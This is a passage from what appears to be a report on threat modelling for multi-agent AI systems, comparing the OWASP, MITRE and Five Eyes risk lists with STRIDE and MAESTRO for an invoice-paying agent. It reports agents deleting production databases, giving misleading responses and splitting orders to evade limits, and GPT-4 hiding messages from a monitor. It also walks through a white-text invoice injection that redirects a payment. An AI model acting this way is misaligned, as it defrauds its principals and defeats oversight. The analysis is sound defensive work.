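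In a 2025 study summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues ran seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and also found that they often performed little better than single agents. They identified 14 types of failure, including unclear roles, information lost between agents, and the wrong agent ending the task too early. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the study's failure rates of 41% to 87% as rates "in production". These rates come from a researchers' set of tasks, so they are weak evidence about the systems companies run.

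The same paper's more serious objection is that most comparisons can't separate the effect of a team's structure from the effect of the information each agent sees. Kim and colleagues controlled prompts, tools and computing, but dividing a task among agents also divides the information, so the objection probably applies to their results as well. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests included an attacker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding agents doesn't reliably improve performance, but it provides little evidence of how far a hijacked agent's influence would spread.

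### Safeguards and how far they have been tested

To authenticate messages between agents, the Five Eyes agencies recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with a cryptographic certificate, and checks that each message is intact and recent. These measures defeat forged, altered and replayed messages. They don't stop an agent from passing on a misread invoice, because the message really does come from that agent. A hijacked agent can also send properly authenticated messages.

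Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and applying strict controls wherever work passes from one agent to another. For the invoice team, the payment agent could accept only a supplier number and an amount in fixed fields, and look up the purchase order itself. A hijacked planner could then no longer send it persuasive instructions, although it could still send a wrong supplier number or amount.

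Resource limits address the loops. The agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and they would prohibit agents from starting unapproved delegations without an expiry time. A deployer also needs limits that cover all the agents together, because a cap of five sub-agents per agent still allows 25 at the second level and 125 at the third, and a spending limit on each order did not stop the laptop purchase. A single budget shared by all the agents would solve both problems.

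Monitoring has to cover the whole fleet for the same reason. The agencies call for unified logs of all interactions between agents, since fragmented logs make it hard to find out which agent caused a wrong payment. With unified logs, someone could also spot two orders to one supplier on the same afternoon. But reading the messages may not reveal coordination that agents conceal. In one experiment described by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time. The researchers had asked it to do so, so this is evidence of ability, not inclination.

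The evidence for these safeguards is uneven. Authentication, isolation and rate limits have long been used in ordinary computing, but the agencies report no tests of how well they contain failures in teams of agents. The agencies also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate agent security reliably. Checks by other agents have better support from the 22.7% reduction that Kim and colleagues measured, but that evidence covers only accidental errors.

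Using different models for the worker and the checker is an obvious way to reduce shared blind spots, but it can lower performance. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in orchestrated teams for a web research task, the teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed debating teams gained 2 points. The mixed teams contained weaker models, so these results don't show that diversity itself is harmful. Kim and colleagues also did not measure whether different models catch more of each other's errors.

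Deployers can test their systems by inserting a fault on purpose, which the agencies recommend and call chaos testing. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a good design. Some agents receive a false passage as part of their task, while others receive a true passage, an irrelevant one or meaningless filler of similar length. Single agents are tested under the same conditions. The comparison separates the effect of the falsehood from that of having more to read, and the effect of the team from the weakness of one model. For the invoice team, the company could insert a wrong amount at the reader agent and count how often it reaches the bank's test system.

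## How the main lists of agent risks divide the field

Companies that test their agents with deliberate faults often use published lists of agent risks as a starting point for choosing which faults to try. The main lists come from the Five Eyes agencies, OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance) and MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government).

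A list of agent risks describes what can go wrong but not where to look for it in a particular system. An accounts department can learn from a list that attackers plant false entries in agents' memories, but it has to examine its own invoice agent to find out that the agent saves a note about each supplier and reads it before the next payment. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and mitigations, sets out questions for threat modelling, and a list helps mainly with the question of what can go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners accordingly recommend the OWASP and MITRE lists as material for an organisation's own threat modelling.

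### What the lists contain and how they sort it

The Five Eyes guide has five categories, which mostly follow the source of the trouble:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, or from someone stealing or faking its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from decisions made before the agent starts work, such as adding an unvetted component or failing to separate one agent's environment from another's.
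- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, deceive people or follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. One example is squatting, where an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name close to a genuine one.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted, for instance because the logs are huge and repetitive.

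The agencies sort risks loosely. They introduce the confused deputy problem under privilege, but put a plain case of it, the update agent that deleted firewall logs, under behaviour. They put a model's factual mistakes under accountability, but hallucinations that spread between agents under structure. Accountability also fits poorly with the other four categories, because poor logs rarely cause the damage but make it hard to explain afterwards.

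OWASP has two lists for agents. *Agentic AI* first appeared in February 2025 with fifteen threats, including memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise. OWASP worked from a diagram of a typical agent, so the threats largely follow the system's components. It chose not to use an established threat-modelling method, partly because such methods can put off newcomers. However, it advises practitioners to choose one and points to the agent-specific additions in MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's layered framework.

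*Agentic AI* covers only threats that are new or different in agents and refers readers to six other documents for the rest, so a deployer who read only this one would miss a good deal. For example, the December 2025 revision still leaves supply-chain attacks to OWASP's list for language-model applications, although OWASP gave them their own entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications that same month.

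The Top 10 is the shorter and newer of the two agent lists. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name a case for six of its entries:

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted instructions make the agent pursue an attacker's aim | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Destructive output from Amazon Q |
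| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | – |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a malicious or altered outside component | Attack through a GitHub tool |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT, an early agent |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory or context distorts later decisions | Attack on Gemini's memory |
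| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | – |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | – |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | – |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Database deletion at Replit, a coding platform |

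OWASP's press release for the list, OWASP (2025), still uses an earlier name for ASI01, "Agent Behavior Hijacking", so numbers are more reliable than names for matching risks across OWASP's documents.

The ten entries are defined by different principles. Memory is a component, goal hijacking is something an attacker does, and a cascade is a pattern of damage, so one attack can match several entries. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates ASI09 with an agent that declares a supplier payment safe because of a poisoned memory entry, which leads a finance operator to approve the fraudulent payment. The example would illustrate ASI06 equally well.

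MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, is more consistent because it sorts by what an attacker does. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting access or stealing data, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. The techniques for agents include poisoning an agent's context and sending data out through its tool calls. This arrangement helps defenders follow an attack and check whether their monitoring would detect each step, but it is less helpful when there is no attacker.

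### The PocketOS deletion under each list

The deletion of PocketOS's production database in April 2026 is a good test of the categories because several things went wrong at once and no attacker was involved. OWASP's separate Top 10 for applications built on language models, which it updated in August 2026, also belongs in the comparison because it includes excessive agency.

| List | Main sorting principle | Where the deletion fits | Difficulty |
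|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes categories | Source of the risk | Privilege, design and configuration, behaviour | Three categories apply equally well |
| OWASP's agentic threats | Component | Privilege compromise, tool misuse | Nobody had issued the agent the token |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Mixed | ASI02, ASI03 or ASI10 | The choice depends on why the agent acted |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker technique | Searching for unsecured credentials | There was no attacker |
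| OWASP's language-model Top 10 | Mixed | Excessive agency | The entry is very broad |

Under the Five Eyes categories, the token's wide access is a privilege risk. Railway's immediate deletion of volumes through its API is a design and configuration risk, and the agent's decision to fix a credential mismatch by deleting something is a behaviour risk. All three labels are correct, and each risk has a different fix: a narrower token, a delay before deletion, or a more cautious agent.

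The PocketOS deletion is harder to classify under OWASP's agentic Top 10. ASI03 (identity and privilege) fits better than ASI10 (rogue agents), since its draft description starts with weak scoping, which was the problem with the token. The draft description of ASI10 in Sotiropoulos's slides covers "compromised or malicious" agents, and there is no good evidence that the PocketOS agent was either. However, Sotiropoulos files the Replit case under ASI10, and that precedent would put the PocketOS deletion there too. In his account, Replit's agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses. The choice matters because a team that files the event under rogue agents will probably look at monitoring first, while a team that files it under identity and privilege will look for other forgotten tokens.

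*Agentic AI* comes close to describing the event under privilege compromise, where OWASP warns that agents will exploit any misconfiguration or gap in access. ATLAS lists searching a machine for unsecured credentials as an attacker's technique, and the agent did much the same thing. A security team could still use ATLAS to plan defences by treating the agent as the attacker, though this wouldn't explain why a coding tool on a routine job behaved that way.

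Excessive agency fits the deletion best. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it as damaging actions that result from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, mainly because the application has too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The definition requires neither an attacker nor a rogue agent. But it also covers most of the harmful actions described in earlier sections, so an engineer can't tell from the label alone what to fix.

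### How OWASP chose and ranked the entries

The agentic Top 10 rests on expert opinion. OWASP's press release says that more than 100 people gave input and that a review board, which included members from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, provided further evaluation. OWASP calls the resulting guidance "data-driven", but neither the release nor the launch article by Sotiropoulos and colleagues gives incident counts or explains how OWASP ranked the risks.

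The evidence consists of named cases and is thin in places. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks "are not theoretical", but they name no case for four of them. EchoLeak was only a demonstration, and the Auto-GPT attack came from the security firm Positive Security. Such cases can justify including a risk on a list, but not how high it is ranked.

Many of the contributors and supporters also sell products meant to protect against the listed risks. In the press release, one company praises the list and then immediately recommends its own software. Security firms see attacks that others miss, so their involvement is valuable, but their commercial interest is a reason to want figures as well as opinions.

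OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications does use incident data. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, says in its announcement (OWASP, 2026) that the project tested expert judgement against thousands of real incidents. According to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to read them. The classifiers identified 6,639 (about 86%) with enough detail to sort. Wilson told ReversingLabs that, for the first time in three years, the project had enough data to weigh in the decision.

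Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes the community vote of experts as still the main basis for the list. OWASP's announcement does not state how much weight the incident data carried.

The vote still has a large effect on the ranking. Prompt injection ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, and the hijacking competition gives independent reason to take injection seriously. But the same explanation could be given for any risk that experts fear and that rarely appears in the records, and if low counts can always be put down to good defences, the data can't show that the experts are wrong.

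The choice of categories may also have lowered the count of prompt injections. The list has separate entries for prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and EchoLeak, for example, involved both. If the classifiers gave each incident a single label based on its outcome, prompt injection would look rare even if attackers used it often.

Other entries moved for a mixture of reasons. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Unbounded consumption, in which excessive use of a model runs up costs or disrupts a service, rose from tenth to sixth. OWASP attributes this rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem. Misinformation is among the most frequent problems in the incident data but rose only from ninth to seventh. Improper output handling, where an application passes on a model's output without checking it, was fifth in 2025 and is listed last in SC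 Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The ranks combine how often something happens, how much experts worry about it, and what it costs to prevent. A deployer can't separate these factors using the rank alone, and its own system matters more than the rank. For example, a company whose agent has no long-term memory doesn't need to spend time on false notes left over from earlier sessions. OWASP (2025) describes the agentic Top 10 as a starting point.

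### Harms the lists barely cover

The agentic Top 10 gives less attention to accidents than to attacks. In the short draft descriptions that Sotiropoulos presents, only ASI03 and ASI08 clearly allow for an accident. The other eight involve an attacker, hostile input, or a compromised or malicious agent. His longer explanations are less restrictive, and the Replit example involves no outside attacker. But a reader who relied on the short descriptions could easily conclude that an agent is safe if nobody attacks it.

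The lists also mostly take the point of view of the organisation that runs the agent. When an assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, its user lost nothing, so someone looking for threats to that user's data, money or accounts would have found no damage. Sotiropoulos likewise describes a rogue agent as an insider threat to the organisation it works in, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed another company. ASI10 can describe their behaviour, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask which outsiders might get hurt. A company can correct for this by including harm to customers, suppliers and strangers in its own threat model.

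A slow loss of human skill is harder to fit into these lists. ASI09 concerns a person whom an agent misleads into approving something harmful, but a clerk can lose her skill without being deceived. If she approves the invoice agent's payments for two years, and nearly all of them are correct, she may gradually forget how to recognise a forged invoice. The Five Eyes agencies recommend training staff in AI literacy, but knowing how agents work doesn't preserve the ability to do the accounts. Incident databases won't reveal the problem either, because it produces no incident until a forgery gets through. The company would have to test for it directly, perhaps by having clerks check a sample of invoices unaided every few months and tracking their error rates.

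Some effects of agents are not security problems. Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, like the software at German petrol stations, may work exactly as their owners hoped, without any breach or data theft. The Five Eyes agencies say that interactions between agents can amplify bias and that operators should monitor it, but they give the subject little space. Security organisations can fairly reply that such matters are not their job, but a company that uses a security list as its complete register of agent risks may miss them.

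Combining lists helps only partly. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to other security, governance and compliance frameworks. It can help a company avoid counting the same risk more than once because it has different names. But the crosswalk starts from vulnerabilities already on those lists, so it leaves out any harm that all four omit, such as the clerk's lost skill.

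## MAESTRO, a threat model in layers, applied to an agent that pays invoices

A company that has read the lists still has to examine its own agent part by part. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method for doing so. Ken Huang, who runs an AI training and consulting company and co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's working groups on AI safety, introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) to address gaps in older methods, starting with STRIDE. The Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, posted the article on its website in February 2025 and has since adopted the framework.

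### STRIDE and its six categories

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to the security firm Bishop Fox's article *Taking Maestro in Stride*. Analysts usually draw a diagram of a system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then check each part for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE.

| Category | Meaning | Example for the invoice agent |
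|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a bank account number in the supplier database |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | A clerk denies having requested a payment, and the logs can't settle it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who shouldn't see it | The agent emails one supplier's prices to another |
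| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A flood of fake invoices holds up the genuine ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights beyond those granted | A clerk who may only read invoices gets the agent to pay one |

### What STRIDE misses and what it doesn't

Huang regards STRIDE as a good starting point that needs new categories before it can handle agents, and he makes much the same complaint about five other methods. He is mainly concerned with three gaps:

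- Autonomy makes an agent's actions hard to predict, and its goals can drift from what its owner intended. Huang's example is a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses instead of gains.
- Learned models are open to attacks that ordinary programs don't face. An attacker can poison the training data, craft inputs that fool the model, or copy the model by sending it many queries.
- Agents interact. They may collude to manipulate a market, or compete for resources in a way that harms everyone.

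The complaint about learned models is the least convincing. Poisoning a training set is tampering, and copying a model through its public interface is information disclosure. Huang's own lists of threats for MAESTRO include data tampering, repudiation and denial of service, which are all STRIDE categories. STRIDE includes no reminder to check the training data, but one could be added without a new category. Crafted inputs fit less well, because a fraudster who prints an invoice so that the model misreads it hasn't altered anything that belongs to the company.

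Huang's argument about interaction is stronger. When the two purchasing agents split the laptop order to stay under their limit, neither impersonates anyone, alters a record or exceeds its rights, so an analyst could go through all six categories and miss the split.

Bishop Fox analyzes a hypothetical agent that books flights for a company's employees. In the simplest version, the agent only retrieves approved vendors and travel profiles from an internal database. All six STRIDE categories apply, and replacing the agent with an ordinary program wouldn't materially change the threats, so a company with an agent like this has little reason to learn a new method.

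The difficulty begins when the agent chooses its own steps and interacts with outside services. Bishop Fox points out that such an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. The invoice agent is a process when it makes a payment, a data store when it keeps notes on suppliers, and an actor when it writes to a supplier. An analyst who draws it only as a process will probably ask only the questions that apply to a process.

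Two of Bishop Fox's examples fall largely outside STRIDE. In one, an airline moves part of its price from the ticket into extra fees, so the agent picks an expensive flight as the "cheapest". The airline hasn't faked an identity or altered anyone's data. In the other, an employee writes a date with the day first, the agent reads it with the month first, and the employee gets a flight on the wrong day without anyone having attacked the system. STRIDE covers most attacks on an agent, but it is weak on mistakes and on outsiders who exploit the agent's goal by legitimate means.

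Bishop Fox recommends using both STRIDE, for an overview of the actors and trust boundaries, and MAESTRO, for a closer look at the agent itself. If the booking agent can write to the database of travel approvals, the STRIDE category (tampering) describes what could happen, and the MAESTRO layer (deployment and infrastructure) shows which team should fix it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* reports a similar combination in TITO, a tool that scans software code for threats. With a variant of STRIDE alone, TITO would flag a database query as open to attack but miss that the query's contents came from a model's tool call, which came from user input that had crossed three trust boundaries unchecked. Adding MAESTRO revealed that chain. Huang co-wrote the article, and Bishop Fox sells threat modelling. Their examples show how the methods work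 together, but only a controlled comparison could show that MAESTRO finds more real threats.

### The invoice agent in seven layers

Huang's procedure has six steps. The company divides its system into seven layers, goes through the threats listed for each one, and looks for threats that cross layers. It then assesses how likely and serious each threat is, plans safeguards, and puts them in place while monitoring for new threats.

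Suppose the company runs its invoice agent on a rented cloud server. Every morning the agent reads the new invoices in the accounts inbox, looks up each supplier in a database of names and bank accounts, and sends payments of up to $50,000 each through the bank's payment interface. It keeps notes on suppliers between sessions and writes a log. A separate AI program screens incoming invoices for fraud, and some suppliers have their own agents that chase late payments.

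One threat and one safeguard at each layer might look like this:

1. Foundation models are the AI models at the core of the system. A fraudster could design an invoice on which a person reads $1,250 and the model reads $12,500. The company can have ordinary code compare every amount with the purchase order, which works however badly the model reads.
2. Data operations are the stores and pipelines that supply the agent with information, here the supplier database and the agent's notes. Someone could plant a false bank account in the database. The company can give the agent read-only access and have a clerk confirm every change by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.
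3. Agent frameworks are the software from which the agent is built, including the harness. The open-source library that extracts text from invoices could receive a malicious update, which would then run with the agent's access. The company can stay on a version it has checked and scan each update before installing it.
4. Deployment and infrastructure means the cloud server and everything that keeps it running. An intruder on the server could copy the payment key and pay himself without involving the agent at all. The company can keep the key in a secrets manager, a service that releases keys only to approved programs.
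5. Evaluation and observability covers tests, logs and alerts. If the model writes the log entries, a hijacked model can describe a fraudulent payment as routine. The harness should instead record the actual tool call and the source of each value in it.
6. Security and compliance cuts vertically through all the other layers. A fraudster could try different wordings against a similar screening program until one gets through. A fixed rule that the agent may pay only accounts in the supplier database still applies after the screening program has failed.
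7. The agent ecosystem is where agents deal with users, businesses and other agents. A fraudster's agent could pose as a supplier's agent and demand payment to a new account. The company can require agents to prove their identity with certificates before it accepts any message from them.

Huang's list for the security layer is oddly narrow. All seven entries concern AI programs that a company uses as security tools. A company with no such program would find nothing there to examine, though it would still need rules about which accounts the agent may pay.

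None of the seven lists includes prompt injection, although it is probably the biggest threat to an agent that reads strangers' email. Huang names it only later in the article, as a threat to chatbots that accept a wide range of inputs. The nearest entries are "agent goal manipulation" and "agent tool misuse", both listed under the agent ecosystem. A careful analyst could infer from these that an invoice might contain hostile instructions, but one working down the lists might miss it.

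### One attack across the layers

Suppose a fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice for $48,000 and adds a line in white text. It says that the supplier has a new bank account and that the accounts department has already confirmed the change. The screening program finds nothing wrong with the invoice. The attack then moves through the system as follows:

1. The email arrives from outside, through the agent ecosystem.
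2. The data pipeline converts the invoice to plain text, in which white letters look the same as black ones.
3. The foundation model accepts the claim and proposes a payment to the new account.
4. The harness, part of the agent framework, checks the amount against the $50,000 limit and passes the call on.
5. The payment key on the server is valid for any payee, so the bank makes the payment.
6. The model writes in the log that it has paid a registered supplier and verified the account.
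7. At the end of the month, a compliance check compares the log with the invoice, finds that the supplier and the amount match, and approves the payment.

If the agent has also saved the new account number in its notes, it will send the payment for the supplier's next genuine invoice to the fraudster too.

The danger comes from how one layer relies on another. The bank relies on the harness to have checked the payee, and the compliance check relies on a log that the hijacked model wrote. Someone who reviewed the layers one at a time might find little to worry about, because the text conversion works as intended, the payment is within the limit, the key is valid and the log entry is complete.

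Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, calls such places seams. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but the network allowed it. Huang argues that someone reviewing only the network would have found a routine misconfiguration, and someone reviewing only the prompt would have found just an incorrect sentence. "A prompt is a claim, not a control," he writes. He proposes keeping the limits in a single file that supplies both the wording of the prompt and the rules of the network, so that the two can't differ. The invoice company could likewise keep its payment limit in one file that supplies both the agent's standing instructions and the limit the harness enforces.

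The original MAESTRO article lists five cross-layer threats: supply-chain attacks, lateral movement from one layer to another, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread from agent to agent. None of them quite describes the false invoice. Privilege escalation comes closest, but the fraudster never gains any rights of his own. He tricks the agent into misusing the rights it already has, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

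STRIDE also handles this attack fairly well. The false invoice is spoofing, the false note is tampering, and the misleading log creates a repudiation problem. MAESTRO adds the order of events, which helps the company decide where to stop the attack. The best place is just before the bank pays, because the fraudster can vary the wording, the hiding place and the excuse, but he always needs the money to reach an account he controls. Checking the payee against the supplier database would therefore stop many different attacks. A better log would only help the company discover the fraud afterwards.

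### Ranking the threats by expected loss

For the fourth step, Huang tells readers to use "the risk measurement and risk matrix", but the article contains neither, so a company needs its own scoring method. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, part of a later playbook, adds some of the groundwork. Its early phases cover the business context, the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the movement of valuable assets, and identifying threats comes only in phase six. This order suits the invoice agent because a company that expects ordinary fraudsters can spend less time on thieves who want to copy its model.

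Expected loss is a simple way to score a threat. For a hijack through a hostile invoice, the expected loss per month is

E = n × h × (1 − s) × L

where n is the number of hostile invoices that arrive in a month, h is the share that hijack the agent, s is the share of hijacks that a safeguard stops, and L is the loss from each one that gets through.

Suppose 20 hostile invoices arrive each month and 5% of them, or one a month, hijack the agent. If each hijack takes the full $50,000 that the agent can pay, and nothing stops it, the expected loss is $50,000 a month. These figures and all those that follow are invented.

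The company now lowers the limit to $2,000 and adds a payee check that stops 90% of fraudulent payments. The expected loss becomes

20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $200

The limit alone would have reduced it to $2,000, and the payee check alone to $5,000. The drawback of the lower limit is that a clerk has to handle every genuine invoice above $2,000.

Losses in a single month can be well above the average. With 20 independent attempts a month, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance of three or more is about 7.5%, so under the old limit the company would lose $150,000 or more in roughly one month in 13. A small firm that could afford the average loss might not survive such a month.

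The same arithmetic lets the company compare threats from different layers. In this table, both new controls run in the harness:

| Threat | Events per month | Loss per event before the controls | Expected monthly loss before | Expected monthly loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack through a hostile invoice | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $200 |
| Theft of the payment key | 0.01 | $500,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
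| Honest misreading of an amount | 2 | $400 | $800 | $800 |
| Leak of bank details through the log | 0.02 | $10,000 | $200 | $200 |

Before the changes, hostile invoices account for nearly all of the $56,000 total. Afterwards the total is $6,200, most of it from the stolen key. A thief with the key sends requests straight to the bank, bypassing any controls that run in the harness.

If the bank enforced the same two controls, a thief who tried ten payments would get an average of $2,000 instead of $500,000, and the expected loss from key theft would drop to $20 a month. The calculation is most useful for comparisons like this one, where moving the controls would still be the better choice if the guesses used in the calculation were wrong by a factor of five.

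The formula also assumes one payment per hijack. If a hijacked agent can make 25 payments of $2,000 in a session, the lower limit achieves nothing by itself. The company needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment.

### Why attackers spoil the estimate

An estimate of this kind works reasonably well for accidental misreadings, because adding a safeguard doesn't make the model misread more invoices. But fraudsters respond to safeguards, and each number in the formula partly depends on what they decide to do after the company has made its changes.

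Suppose a fraudster finds a wording that hijacks the agent half the time. He also learns that he can get past the payee check by first registering as a small supplier, so the check now stops only 20% of fraudulent payments. Since email costs almost nothing, he sends 200 invoices a month instead of 20. The expected loss is then

200 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $160,000

This is more than three times the loss before the company did anything, even though both safeguards are still working as designed. The 90% figure was true of the frauds the company had tested, but fraudsters have a reason to look for the other 10%.

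More data from the past wouldn't solve this. A year of records shows how often last year's attacks worked, but a successful attacker will repeat his method until someone stops him. Attackers' tools also improve, so h can rise even if the model stays the same. Some fraudsters may instead decide that $2,000 isn't worth the effort and go elsewhere, which would help the company. The company can't know in advance which response will dominate.

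Unlike a percentage, a cap that the bank enforces holds whatever the invoice contains. If the bank limited the agent's total payments to newly registered suppliers to $10,000 a month, the fraudster with 200 invoices could take no more than that by this route. The company can therefore use estimated rates to decide what to fix first, and rely on caps to prevent losses it couldn't bear.

### The second version

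The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2*, released on 22 June 2026 and marked for open peer review, expands the framework from seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. The main reason it gives is that agents act directly on a company's working systems, whereas earlier AI produced outputs that a person had to act on. It compares a compromised agent to an insider who has legitimate credentials and works at machine speed. The false invoice fits this description well, since the bank receives a valid request from an authorised system. The Alliance also wants companies to design security into agents from the start.

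The ten layers come from a reference architecture that the Alliance published on the same day. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) names the three domains. The last column here infers from those names where the parts of the invoice agent would go:

| Domain | Layers | Parts of the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge | 1–3 | Cloud server, model, supplier database |
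| Agency, Environment, and Execution | 4–7 | Harness, inbox, payment tool |
| Governance and Accountability | 8–10 | Payment rules, agent's identity, log |

The first version has a single vertical layer for security and compliance. The second has several cross-cutting layers, which cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. This looks like an improvement, especially for identity. The question of whose authority an agent is using comes up at every layer, but the first version lists attacks on an agent's identity as one of many threats in the agent ecosystem layer.

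The Cloud Security Alliance describes the cross-cutting layers as enforcing a centralised "Trust Control Plane". Its related draft, *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), defines a similar term, the agentic control plane, as all the controls across the ten layers that let an agent's owner keep authority over what the agent does. For the invoice agent, these would include the payment limit, the means of cancelling its key and the switch that stops it. No single product provides all of these controls, and the draft warns that an attack on them is an attack on the owner's ability to govern the agent. Peer review of the draft closed on 10 July 2026.

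The reference architecture also includes a table of controls and separate threat models for different types of agent, and its advice aligns with OWASP's Top 10 for agents. Separate threat models could let the invoice company skip many threats that don't apply to its agent.

The new version hasn't yet replaced the old one in practice. Huang still described MAESTRO as a seven-layer framework in his August 2026 analysis. "Layer 4" is deployment and infrastructure in the first version, but in the second it belongs to the domain for agency, environment and execution. Reporting a threat by its layer number can therefore mislead readers unless they know which version it refers to.

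### Weaknesses of the layered approach

The layers overlap, so two competent analysts can put the same threat in different layers. Bishop Fox does this within a single article, which discusses an agent's excessive permissions under security and compliance and later calls them an issue for deployment and infrastructure. The placement of prompt injection varies even more. Bishop Fox puts a hostile reply from an airline's website in the agent ecosystem, while *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, assigns a threat from poisoned context to the foundation model because the attack exploits the model's response.

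*Beyond the Mandate* deals with the overlap by setting its own rules. A threat belongs to the foundation model layer only if it depends on how the model behaves. A threat that changes a tool's description can belong to any of three layers, depending on what the attacker changes. Such rules make one analysis consistent, but another team may choose different ones, and the two analyses then can't be compared by counting threats per layer.

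Some of the overlap is in Huang's original lists, where denial of service appears in four layers and poisoned training data appears under both data operations and foundation models. If different teams look after different layers, each may assume that another is handling a shared threat. The company can prevent this by making one person responsible for each threat, whatever its layer. Going from seven layers to ten could make the problem worse unless the boundaries between them are much clearer.

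The lists also contain about 50 threats in no order of importance, 13 of them in the agent ecosystem alone. Several of those 13, such as manipulated agent registries and rigged prices for hiring agents, don't apply to the invoice agent. Huang says that companies should rank threats by likelihood and impact, but he doesn't indicate even roughly which are common. A team with two days for the exercise could easily spend the first on threats that don't matter to it.

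Covering every layer also reveals little about the cause of a failure. When Huang analysed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, both involved all seven layers, so he had to compare what had gone wrong within each layer to distinguish them. He concluded that OpenAI's case was a failure of the model's goals and that Anthropic's was mainly a failure of operations. Anthropic had taken the same view of its own case in July, but by September, after Huang's analysis, it also blamed its models. The layers help investigators organise evidence about where things went wrong, but investigators still need evidence about how the model behaved to determine why.

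Harm to outsiders is a small part of the framework. The original lists mostly describe damage to the agent, its data or the company that runs it. Users and other businesses appear mainly as victims of malicious agents. Huang's later analysis includes the strangers whose computers ran a malicious package that one of Anthropic's models had published, and it recommends checking that the made-up company names in a test don't belong to real companies. But the original six steps give a company no particular reason to ask who else its agent might hurt.

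The invoice agent could hurt the company's suppliers without any attack. Suppose the payee check wrongly blocks a small supplier that has changed banks, and the supplier can't pay its staff that week. This counts as zero in the expected-loss formula, because the company still has its money. It may look like a success if the company counts every blocked payment as a fraud prevented. The nearest entry in Huang's lists is bias in AI security tools, but it covers systems left without adequate protection. To catch such cases, the company would have to count the honest payments that its safeguards delay.

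## Other threat-modelling methods and how they have been tested

An analyst using MAESTRO could easily overlook the supplier who goes unpaid because of a false fraud alert, since nobody has attacked anything. Some methods with different starting points make such failures easier to see.

| Method | What the company starts with | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses to avoid, and who controls what | Unsafe actions, their causes and rules to prevent them |
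| Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework | The agent's parts, design and capabilities | Scored risks, each with controls |
| ATFAA | A description of the agent | Threats sorted by domain and by STRIDE category |
| MAAIS | The system's life cycle | Controls in seven layers |
| ASTRIDE | A diagram of the system | Threats for each component, written by AI models |

### Unsafe actions instead of attackers

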